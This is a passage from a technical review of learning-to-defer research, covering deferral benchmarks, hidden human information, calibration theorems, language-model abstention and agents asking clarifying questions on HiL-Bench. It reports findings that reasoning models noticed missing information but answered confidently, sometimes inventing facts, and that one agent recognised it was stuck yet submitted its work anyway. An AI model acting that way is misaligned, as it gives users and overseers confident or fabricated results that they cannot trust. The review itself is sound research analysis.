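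| Reoffending predictions | Real | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | Real | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | Real | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Distorted photographs, noise level 80 | Real | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Same, level 95 | Real | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Same, level 110 | Real | 80.9% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
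| Same, level 125 | Real | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Collapsed lung (X-ray) | Real | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Airspace opacity (X-ray) | Real | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

The realizable surrogate beat the threshold by 5 to 10 percentage points with simulated reviewers, but with real reviewers it ranged from 1.0 point worse to 1.4 points better. The threshold was the best method on four of the nine real tasks and averaged 86.6% over all nine, compared with 86.5% for the realizable surrogate and 85.4% for the softmax. Some of these differences amount to only two or three cases, because the test sets for reoffending and distorted photographs had about 200 to 240 cases each.

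The realizable surrogate in the table also blends in an ordinary classification loss, which removes the guarantee. An older loss derived from Madras and colleagues' work has the guarantee. It scored 99.2% on the first artificial dataset but 55.0% on CIFAR-10, the worst result on that dataset.

In Mozannar and colleagues' results with real reviewers, the plain threshold did better than the comparison method on six of the nine tasks. These results don't support their claim that the comparison method outperforms the threshold, or their recommendation to try it first.

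The benchmark doesn't provide enough data to calculate what share of the hindsight oracle's gain any method realized. Mozannar and colleagues show the accuracy of the reviewer alone and the classifier alone only in graphs, and they don't report how often both were wrong. They state that the team often beat both the reviewer and the classifier, but on two further chest X-ray conditions, no method produced a team better than the reviewer alone. For hate speech and the X-rays, the reviewer was one of the annotators whose consensus served as the true answer, which makes the reviewer look more accurate than an outsider would.

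### When a threshold is enough

If the reviewer is equally accurate on every kind of case, Chow's rule applies, and it is enough for the system to defer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Training on the reviewer's answers helps when the reviewer's accuracy varies between kinds of case in a way the system can detect.

Mozannar and Sontag varied this unevenness using chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy they set separately for scans with and without a support device such as a pacemaker. They measured the team by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it. When the radiologist was 70% accurate on both kinds of scan, the softmax surrogate's best AUROC was 0.007 higher than the comparison method's, averaged over five conditions. When the radiologist was 100% accurate on scans with a device and 70% accurate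 on those without, the advantage was 0.027. The plain threshold matched the comparison method only when the radiologist was equally accurate on both kinds of scan.

The same paper has a rare test against a nearly optimal rule. The simulated reviewer was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. The classifier alone was 89.5% accurate, while a rule that knew each tweet's group and the reviewer's accuracy on each group reached 93.2%. The softmax surrogate reached 92.9%, or 92% of that 3.7-point gain, and the comparison method reached 92.4%, or 78% of it. Learning about the reviewer worked well here, but the reviewer's weakness followed one simple pattern, and the benchmark suggests that real reviewers are harder to learn from.

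A developer who already has a good classifier doesn't need to retrain it to measure the gain from learning where the reviewer is strong. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes rejectors that developers add to a finished classifier. One kind learns to predict a number that is negative when only the reviewer is right, and defers the cases with the lowest predictions. A developer can compare such a rejector with a plain threshold on held-out cases before deciding whether to try joint training.

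### Learning from past decisions

Many services record only how the chosen action turned out, not what the right answer was. A lender sees what it earned at the interest rate it offered, but not what it would have earned at another. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, adapt deferral to such records by giving more weight to the outcomes of actions that people rarely took. If people chose an action a quarter of the time in similar cases, each of its outcomes counts four times.

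They tested the method on the Focus dataset, which contains passages from biomedical papers that five crowd workers had labelled. Each correct label earned one point, and each use of a worker subtracted a fixed amount. The table gives total scores on about 300 test cases. The last row is an estimate based on the best worker's reported accuracy of 93%.

| Who decides | No cost per review | Cost of 0.05 | Cost of 0.1 |
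|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen worker | 250.3 ± 4.2 | 235.3 ± 4.2 | 220.3 ± 4.2 |
| Algorithm alone | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.2 ± 2.0 | 231.2 ± 2.0 |
| Team, algorithm trained before rejector | 231.5 ± 2.2 | 231.3 ± 2.0 | 231.0 ± 2.0 |
| Team, both trained jointly | 250.3 ± 1.3 | 237.5 ± 1.8 | 239.7 ± 1.4 |
| Team, joint training and choice of worker | 270.4 ± 2.0 | 257.3 ± 1.9 | 245.2 ± 1.5 |
| Best worker on every case | 279 | 264 | 249 |

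Gao and colleagues report their main result at a review cost of 0.05, which they chose because it made the human and the algorithm complementary. The jointly trained team scored 237.5, compared with 235.3 for the human and 231.2 for the algorithm, but its lead over the human is smaller than the error bars. If the human's and the algorithm's errors were independent, the hindsight oracle would score about 286, and the team would have realized only about 4% of the ideal benefit. When reviews were free, the team only tied with the human.

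The gain is clearer at a cost of 0.1, where the team beat the algorithm by 8.5 points. That result also shows that training fell short at 0.05. The system trained for a cost of 0.1 would have scored at least 239.7 at 0.05, because the lower cost would have applied to each review.

At the two lower costs, choosing among workers helped much more than choosing between an average worker and the algorithm. At a cost of 0.1, choosing among workers added 5.5 points. The personalized system learned never to use the weakest worker, who was right only 64% of the time. Sending every case to the best worker would probably have done even better at all three costs, if that worker had time to handle them all.

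### The price of reviewer labels

To learn where a reviewer is strong, a developer needs cases with both a true answer and that reviewer's answer. These are expensive, and they may go out of date if the reviewer's accuracy changes. Mozannar and Sontag tried to stretch a small supply. They had 50,000 photographs with true labels only and another 5,000 that also had people's answers. They trained a network on the 5,000 to predict when the reviewer would be wrong, used it to fill in the missing information for the 50,000, and trained the deferral system on everything. The team was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.2% for the reviewer alone and 95.1% for the comparison method. (In the later benchmark on the same photographs, with a different network, the comparison method beat the softmax surrogate.)

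*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) extends the idea to a group of reviewers. One network uses a small sample of a reviewer's past decisions to summarize where that person tends to be right and predict how they would do on new images. Those predictions supply the missing training labels. When a new reviewer joins, the system adapts using 50 of their past decisions, without retraining.

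For the last three datasets, the table shows results with simulated reviewers and about 100 labels per reviewer. The final column gives the lowest possible share of the hindsight oracle's gain, calculated as if the oracle were never wrong. The baseline is the better member, except for CIFAR-10H, where it is the reviewer because Mozannar and Sontag don't report the classifier's overall accuracy.

| Dataset | Reviewer | Reviewer alone | Classifier alone | Team | Share of the ideal benefit |
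|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Real | 95.2% | Not reported | 96.3% | At least 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated | 82.0% | 76.3% | 89.1% | At least 39% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Simulated | 82.0% | 90.4% | 93.2% | At least 29% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Simulated | 86.9% | 74.8% | 92.9% | At least 46% |

If errors on CIFAR-10 were independent, the oracle would score 95.7% and the share would be 52%. But the test conditions favoured the method. Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a weak classifier, and each simulated reviewer was perfect on most classes and guessed on the rest, a pattern that a few examples can reveal. They also warn that a few inconsistent answers in a small sample can mislead the method, so it needs clean examples.

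With weaker reviewers, some or all versions did worse than the classifier alone. When each reviewer was perfect on only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the two versions that used a summary of each person's past decisions still beat the classifier by 4 to 5 points. But a version fine-tuned on each reviewer's examples did 4.1 points worse than the classifier, and one trained on everyone's pooled answers did 3.8 points worse. When reviewers were perfect on only two classes, every version did worse than the classifier, by 0.9 to 12.3 points, a loss they would have avoided by never deferring.

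## Why does a deferral rule miss cases in which the person is better?

A rejector can learn where a reviewer is strong only if those strengths follow a pattern in the data it sees. A person often does better because they know something the system doesn't, such as what a patient once said about a medicine. Mozannar and Sontag described this as the hard task in deferral, because the system has to choose who decides even though it lacks the information that makes the person better.

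Suppose 1,000 scans look alike to a system. Its model calls all of them benign with 80% confidence, and 800 are benign. Half of the patients have a medical history that bears on the diagnosis. The doctor knows this history and is right on 95% of these patients. For the other half, the doctor has only a difficult scan and is right on 55%. The model is right on 80% of each half.

The rejector can't distinguish the two halves, so it can defer all of the scans, none of them, or a random share, which gives a result in between. The doctor is right on 75% of the scans overall, so deferring none is better.

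| Who decides | Errors |
|---|---|
| Model on every scan | 200 |
| Doctor on every scan | 250 |
| Doctor on the half with a relevant history, model on the rest | 125 |
| Hindsight oracle, if errors are independent within each half | 50 |

The system realizes none of the oracle's gain of 150 cases. Hidden history accounts for 75 of them and luck for the other 75. The system still does as well as the best achievable rule.

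If the doctor were slightly better, and right on 70% of the second half, the doctor's average accuracy would be 82.5%, and the rejector would make the opposite mistake and defer every scan. That would give 175 errors, still 50 more than a rule that had access to the histories.

More training data doesn't help. With 100 past cases, the estimate of the doctor's accuracy has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so the rejector might defer every scan by mistake. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the estimate is reliably close to the doctor's accuracy of about 75%. The rejector will then keep every scan, including the 500 that the doctor would decide better.

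### How finely a rejector must sort the cases

Hidden information is the extreme form of a more general problem, which Nalisnick and colleagues analyse using calibration with respect to a *grouping*. A predictor is calibrated with respect to a grouping of cases if the probability it gives each case equals the true average in that case's group. A predictor that always gives the overall average is therefore calibrated if all cases form one group, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated if every distinct case is its own group.

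Their rejector estimates the reviewer's chance of being right and defers when that estimate exceeds the model's confidence. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the estimate is calibrated with respect to some grouping of cases, that all cases in a group have the same model confidence, and that ties between reviewer and model are negligible. Under these assumptions, the rejector achieves the lowest possible error rate if and only if no group mixes cases that the best rule would defer with cases it would keep. The rejector makes the same decision for every case in a group, so in a mixed group it decides some cases wrongly.

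Suppose the rejector in the melanoma example uses a single estimate of the doctor's accuracy for both faintly pigmented lesions and those without pigment. The doctor is right on 81.7% of these 300 lesions, so an estimate of 81.7% is calibrated for the group. But the model's confidence is above that estimate on the faintly pigmented lesions, at 85%, and below it on the others, at 65%. The rejector would therefore keep the first kind and defer the second, which is the reverse of the best rule, and the team would make 96 errors instead of 66.

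The rejector can separate the two kinds if it also receives the model's output as an input. Madras and colleagues designed theirs this way, but most later systems estimate the reviewer's accuracy from the case alone. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend always including the output, though they expect it to matter less when the classifier and the rejector share a network.

The theorem implies that the rejector has to do more as the reviewer becomes more expert. An expert draws finer distinctions, so their accuracy may cross above and below the model's in more places, and the rejector has to find each of them. The rejector need not become able to replace the reviewer, though Nalisnick and colleagues suggest it might eventually absorb enough of the reviewer's knowledge to do so. It can predict that a doctor will be good at diagnosing faintly pigmented lesions without being able to diagnose one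 itself.

If the distinctions are visible in the data, more examples or a better model may reveal them. If they depend on hidden information $z$, the best the rejector can do is compare the model's confidence $p(x)$ with the reviewer's accuracy averaged over $z$. Let $r(x)$ be its choice and $r^*(x,z)$ the choice of a rule that also sees $z$. The extra error rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|P(m=y\mid x,z)-p(x)\big|\cdot\mathbb{1}[r(x)\neq r^*(x,z)]\,\Big]$$

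In the example, the rejector makes the wrong choice on half of the scans, and each wrong choice lowers expected accuracy on that scan by 15 percentage points. This lowers overall accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, which is the same 75 errors as before. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, these extra errors disappear only if the hidden information never changes whether the reviewer's accuracy is above or below the model's confidence.

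The condition assumes that the hidden information affects only the reviewer's accuracy, but it often affects the model's too. Suppose the doctor is right on 85% of all patients, while the model is right on 95% of one half and 65% of the other. The doctor's accuracy is always above the model's average of 80%, so the formula gives no excess. The rejector defers every case, and the doctor makes 150 errors per 1,000 patients. A rule that could use information about which half a patient belonged to would defer only the second half, reducing the total to 100 errors.

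### What the experiments tested

Nalisnick and colleagues ran experiments only on combination. For deferral they offer proofs and an illustrative graph, so they don't measure how much hidden information worsens a real deferral system's performance.

In a simulation of combining a model's and a person's judgments, each saw one of two features that determined the probability of "yes". The combining formula received the model's probability but only a yes-or-no answer from the person, which left out most of what the person knew about how likely "yes" was. The formula's output was perfectly calibrated with respect to the model's grouping, but with respect to the person's grouping it was off by an average of 9 percentage points when the features were related and 14 when they were independent.

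The researchers also used ImageNet-16H, which has 28,997 classifications of images by 145 people. They combined one person's answer per image with a neural network's probabilities and varied the network's calibration. The best-calibrated network never produced the best team. The formula for combining them assumed that the two answers were independent once the true class was known, but both were based on the same image, so the formula counted some evidence twice.

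A third experiment, on skin lesions, used simulated people. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, and the model saw only the image, the best-calibrated model did produce the best team. Combining their judgments therefore worked better when they had separate information, whereas in deferral the rejector lacks the information that only the person has.

### Evidence that people know more than the data

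*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a test for whether doctors use knowledge that the recorded data leave out. They must be using such knowledge if they can tell apart patients with identical data better than chance. The researchers applied the test to emergency-room decisions and found signs of this knowledge, even though the screening tool was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Such knowledge may include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which *To Ask or Not to Ask* notes is missing from the standard risk score for stomach and bowel bleeding.

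Patients rarely match exactly, so researchers have to compare similar patients. Grouping patients by risk score is easier, but it shows only that doctors know something the score misses. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that a different algorithm might find that information in the data.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than chance. In one of their datasets, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which teams had succeeded. A model that had only 33 recorded features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But within every such group of photographs, the people's guesses still helped predict the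 outcome.

Such information may still be too weak to justify deferral. Alur and colleagues also studied 500 chest X-rays and found 148 on which all eight models diagnosed a collapsed lung. They report that three radiologists outperformed every model on this group, but they used a correlation measure that gives any model a score of zero if it answers every case the same way, as all eight did here.

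The radiologists had little or no advantage in total right answers, however. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the models were right on 106. Two of the radiologists were right on 107 and the third on 97. Deferring on the whole group would have gained one right answer or lost nine, depending on the radiologist. The radiologists recognized 8 to 20 of the 42 healthy patients but missed 7 to 29 of the sick ones.

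### The no-free-lunch theorem

The doctor in the first example might know when a patient's history is informative and be more confident in those cases, so a deferral rule could use the doctor's confidence. However, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a rule that follows whichever of the person and the AI is more confident can do worse than either alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

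They consider yes-or-no questions on which two or more people or models each give a calibrated probability. A fixed rule, with no randomness, turns those probabilities into an answer and uses nothing else. They call the rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate member, whatever the cases are like. Their theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except when another member is completely certain. (The rule may also break exact 50–50 ties either way.)

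The table shows how following the more confident member can fail, with invented numbers for 120 cases.

| Doctor | Model | Cases | Truly "yes" | Right if one follows the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", 90% sure | "Yes", 90% sure | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| "Yes", 90% sure | "No", 60% sure | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "No", 60% sure | "Yes", 90% sure | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "No", 60% sure | "No", 60% sure | 10 | 8 | 2 |

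The doctor and the model are both calibrated, and each gets 102 cases right alone, but the deferral rule gets only 92 right. The doctor is right in 90% of all the cases the doctor is 90% sure about, but that rate doesn't hold for the ones on which the model disagrees. A calibrated member who is certain, however, is right even when the other disagrees. One safe arrangement is therefore to let one member decide every case and the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

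Chow's rule, a plain confidence threshold, is also of this kind, and in the melanoma example it did worse than both the model and the doctor.

Peng and colleagues describe two ways around the theorem. One is independence between the members' predictions, which nobody can guarantee for a person and a model. The other is data on how the members' answers and the outcomes occur together. In the table, such data would show that "no" is right whenever the two disagree, and following the less confident member would give 112 right answers. Learning to defer uses this kind of data, so the theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee for it. But a rule learned from the data can't make a distinction that depends on something nobody recorded.

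### Collecting the missing information

The most direct remedy is to give the system what the person knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* develops *learning to ask*, which trains one model on the ordinary data and a second on the same data plus human input. A selector predicts how much the second model would reduce the loss and requests the human input when that reduction exceeds a threshold, which depends on the budget for questions.

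The selector still uses only the ordinary data to decide whether to request human input. In the example of the 1,000 scans, it would have to request every patient's history or none. Requesting all of them would take 1,000 questions and could cut the errors from 200 to 125 if the second model learned to use the histories as well as the doctor does.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on about 4,400 chest X-rays that several physicians had read. When the human input was only a verdict of healthy or not, learning to ask did no better than deferral. When the human input was the share of physicians who reported each of four conditions, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferral. But the human and model together beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when the system decided 5% of cases or fewer without human input. Each input also drew on readings by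 at least three physicians.

### Letting the person choose

The doctor could instead choose which cases to decide. If the doctor took the 500 scans with an informative history, the team would make 125 errors, although the doctor would have to glance at all 1,000 scans. If the doctor sorted only 70% of the scans correctly, the team would make 185 errors. Below 62.5%, it would make more errors than the model alone. Real people may not choose well enough. In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, the team failed to beat the AI when people delegated.

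People also have blind spots. A driver may hand over to a self-driving system without knowing about a rough road ahead. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model a person who can't tell some cases apart and so has to hand over all of them or none, like the rejector in the example. They ask how a designer should build the machine for such a user.

The solution is to optimize the AI system for the cases it will actually receive. If travellers never let an AI agent book business trips, for example, its designer can give up some accuracy on those to make it better at personal ones. The best system for this purpose can work far better with people than the system that is most accurate alone, but finding it is computationally hard in general. In simulations, repeatedly adjusting the system to the cases that users handed over often gave good results, though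 not always the best possible. Greenwood and colleagues didn't test this with people.

### Asking for a signal first

Asking a quick question before routing, such as whether the patient's history is relevant, might take less effort. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* describes a formal counterpart, a *cascade* that collects more information at each stage and then decides again whether to stop or pass the case on. For the scans, an answer that was right 70% of the time would lead to the same 185 errors as the doctor's own choice. A trained rejector would also learn to ignore the answer if it was right less than 62.5% of the time, which would avoid the harm of a poor choice by the doctor.

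In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that takes much more work to collect, the person's full answer and confidence. They had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5%. The hindsight oracle would have been right on 78.0%.

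Shi and colleagues then tried several rules for choosing between the answers, using the model's confidence alone or together with the people's. They ran 260 tests on different combinations of dataset, confidence signal, and human and model, half of them with people who had received AI help. Even when the best rule for each test was picked after seeing the results, it was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the people or always using the model, whichever was more accurate. Agreement among the people was a poor guide to whether their answer was right. It had a 64% chance of being higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one. Rules trained to predict from the question alone whom to trust brought no consistent gain either.

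### Combining the answers

Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination more natural than deferral when the person has a lot of hidden information. Combination requires a human answer on every case where it is used, and the answer alone may not be enough. Suppose that 100 patients in each half of the example have a malignant lesion, and that the doctor is equally accurate on malignant and benign ones. The doctor would call 350 lesions malignant, but only 150 of them would be. Since most of the lesions the doctor called malignant would be benign, the best formula would still answer "benign" for every patient and make 200 errors.

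*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* measures this as the gain that an ideal user of the AI's predictions could make by also seeing the human decisions. In this example, the gain is zero if the doctor reports only an answer, but it would be 75 cases if the doctor also reported whether the history was relevant.

A system that combines predictions can also benefit from a reviewer whom a deferral rule would never consult. Suppose a weather forecaster's predictions are always 3 degrees too high, plus a random error with an average square of 1. The forecaster's average squared error is 10, compared with 4 for the model, so a deferral rule would always use the model. Subtracting 3 degrees from each forecast lowers the forecaster's error to 1, which makes consulting them worthwhile for any fee below 3, measured in the same units as squared error.

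*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns such corrections while deciding which answers to buy. Early corrections are poor and can make a useful expert look too expensive, so the method allows for the error from unfinished learning. On four streams of test data, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the purchased answers unchanged. It predicts numbers rather than categories, and it needs the true outcome after every decision, which many services never get.

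## Do language models and agents stop and ask when they should?

A language model can act as its own rejector by replying that it doesn't know, pointing out a false assumption in the question, or asking the user for a missing detail. The user often has the information that the model lacks. For instance, someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram has left out the dog's weight. The model should ask for it, because it can't work out the weight from veterinary knowledge.

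*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, which mix questions a model should answer directly with more than 35,000 that it should not. Some of the latter have no known answer, rest on a false premise or call for a personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. Some of the maths and science questions are ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted.

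A small language model judged whether each response abstained, counting caveats and requests for clarification as well as a plain "I don't know". It was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. The main score was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This equals the share of the ideal benefit if the ideal is to abstain on every unanswerable question and the baseline is never to abstain. Recall ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

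The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the training had made one of the models, s1.1, more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that something was missing but still gave definite final answers, sometimes inventing facts to fill the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

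One likely cause is training that rewards only right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage of training. Imitating good responses and learning from people's preferences raised abstention in most scenarios. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered it. A different reward may raise abstention, judging by the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). A prompt that described when to abstain also led models to abstain more often when they should, without much needless abstention.

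The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The problem it isolates is more lasting, because a confidence threshold doesn't solve it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that detecting a probable error and detecting an unanswerable question require different signals. The usual methods estimate only how uncertain the answer is, and a model can have high confidence in its answer to a question that rests on a false premise.

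### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace much of this behaviour to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

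They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

The penalty is 1 point for a break-even confidence of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, which would put the break-even at 67%.) This is Chow's rule with $c=1-t$. Ordinary grading is the case $c=1$, in which abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer.

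Suppose a model is certain of 70 answers out of 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains on the other 30, and 76 on average if it guesses. With a penalty of 3 points per error, abstaining still scores 70, but guessing scores only 4 on average.

Kalai and colleagues prove what such tests reward, but they ran no experiment on how strongly benchmark scores shape the training of commercial models. Training experiments support their argument about rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training with right-or-wrong rewards often harms calibration and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problem. In the method it proposes, the model states its confidence in each answer, and a *Brier score*, the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, is subtracted from the reward. This improved both accuracy and calibration.

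*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from penalties like those above. Let $v$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ now be the confidence that the model states. Multiplying the points by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, or $v-t$ in both cases. The answer counts only at targets up to $p$. Adding up the points over all targets and doubling the total gives

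$$R=2\int_0^p (v-t)\,dt=2pv-p^2=v-(p-v)^2$$

If the model states a chance $p$ of being right and the true chance is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq-p^2$, which is highest when $p=q$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $q^2$, so being right more often also increases it.

Some public tests now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* consists of factual questions from many fields. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Answering therefore raises a model's score, on average, only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the latest results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

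Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined about 10%. Even if it would have got every declined question wrong, declining avoided only about 31% of its potential errors. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on at most 66%, so it was wrong on at most about 12% and declined at least 22%. It ranks first because it declined about two-thirds or more of the questions that it didn't get right. Accuracy has risen quickly since April 2026, when the highest that Artificial Analysis had measured was 57%, for GPT-5.5.

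### HiL-Bench

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, face a harder version of the same choice. An agent may discover that information it needs is missing only after it has started work, and a wrong guess can ruin the later steps. Asking for that information is closer to learning to ask than to deferral, since the person supplies a fact and the agent finishes the task. However, the agent must also work out what to ask.

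*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 300 tasks. Half are software problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are from BIRD and ask for an SQL database query. Annotators introduced 1,131 *blockers*, three to five per task. A blocker is a gap that prevents a correct solution and that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing.

About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", which users could define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a request for statistics on northern California schools names southern ones. The researchers rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could resolve with a common default, such as three retries. Many blockers emerge only during the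 work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone.

Each agent worked under three conditions: with no help, with the answer to every blocker provided at the start, and with the option to question a simulated person. The simulated person is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with a hidden list of blockers. If a question targets a blocker on the list, this model returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

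The table shows how often agents passed a task in at least one of three attempts. The fifth column divides the pass rate when the agent could ask by the pass rate with full information.

| Tasks | Model | Full information | Could ask | Ratio | Blockers resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 6% | 15% | 25% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 20% | 23% | 38% |
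| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 38% | 60% | 47% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 42% | 62% | 62% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 4% | 26% | 69% |
| Software | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 3% | 31% | 61% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 8% | 38% | 57% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 17% | 36% | 28% |

The ratio equals the share of the ideal benefit if agents never pass without help. Elfeki and colleagues describe pass rates without help as near zero and kept only tasks on which that rate was at most 5%. If that rate were 5%, Opus 4.6's share would fall from 42% to 38% on SQL and from 17% to 11% on software.

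The paper's summary figures differ because they combine the two kinds of task. Combined pass rates fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when agents could ask. The 24% is Opus 4.6's result in a second table, where it passed 39% of SQL tasks and 9% of software tasks instead of 38% and 12%.

To measure the asking itself, Elfeki and colleagues combine the last two columns. *Precision* $P$ is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall $R$ is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Their harmonic mean is

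$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The highest Ask-F1 among the four models was 62%, for Opus 4.6 on SQL.

The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.0 questions per SQL task, although the tasks had four blockers on average, and mostly proceeded on false assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, many of them too broad. Opus 4.6 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. With no one to ask, it did this in 45% of the SQL failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. With the simulated person available, it did so in 40% of them. Each percentage is based on only 20 failures.

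### What the pass rate measures

The agents look worse at asking when judged by pass rate than by recall, because they have to resolve every blocker in a task to pass it. An agent with a 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others, would resolve all four in 15% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 38% of the time. Opus 4.6 resolved 62% of the SQL blockers and passed 38% of the tasks. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matches its actual pass rate. The all-or-nothing rule could therefore account for most of the difference between recall and pass rate for these two models, but the GPT models passed more SQL tasks than the calculation predicts.

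Recall is a more lenient measure than pass rate because it gives credit for each blocker the model asks about. On SQL, Opus 4.6 realized 62% of the ideal benefit by recall and about 40% by pass rate. The better measure depends on the work. A database query with one wrong assumption out of four is still wrong, so pass rate suits it better. Recall makes more sense when a colleague will correct the work, because three good questions would still leave them less to fix.

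HiL-Bench also includes only tasks that an agent needs help to complete. An agent that always looked for something to ask would therefore not hurt its pass rate, and its Ask-F1 would fall only if it asked irrelevant questions. In ordinary work, many tasks are clear enough to complete without asking, and needless questions waste the time that the agent is supposed to save.

The simulated person knows every answer, never gives a wrong one and is always available, so asking it is more useful than asking real colleagues would be. But the simulation rejects broad questions that a colleague might answer helpfully, and it resolves at most one blocker per question, even if the question covers two. In a validation test, it failed to recognize 9% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant.

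### Newer models and instructions to ask

Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The scores appear to be pass rates over three attempts on both kinds of task combined. Muse Wonder 1.0's pass rate with full information can't exceed 100%, so if it passed no more than 5% of tasks without help, it realized at least 79% of the ideal benefit.

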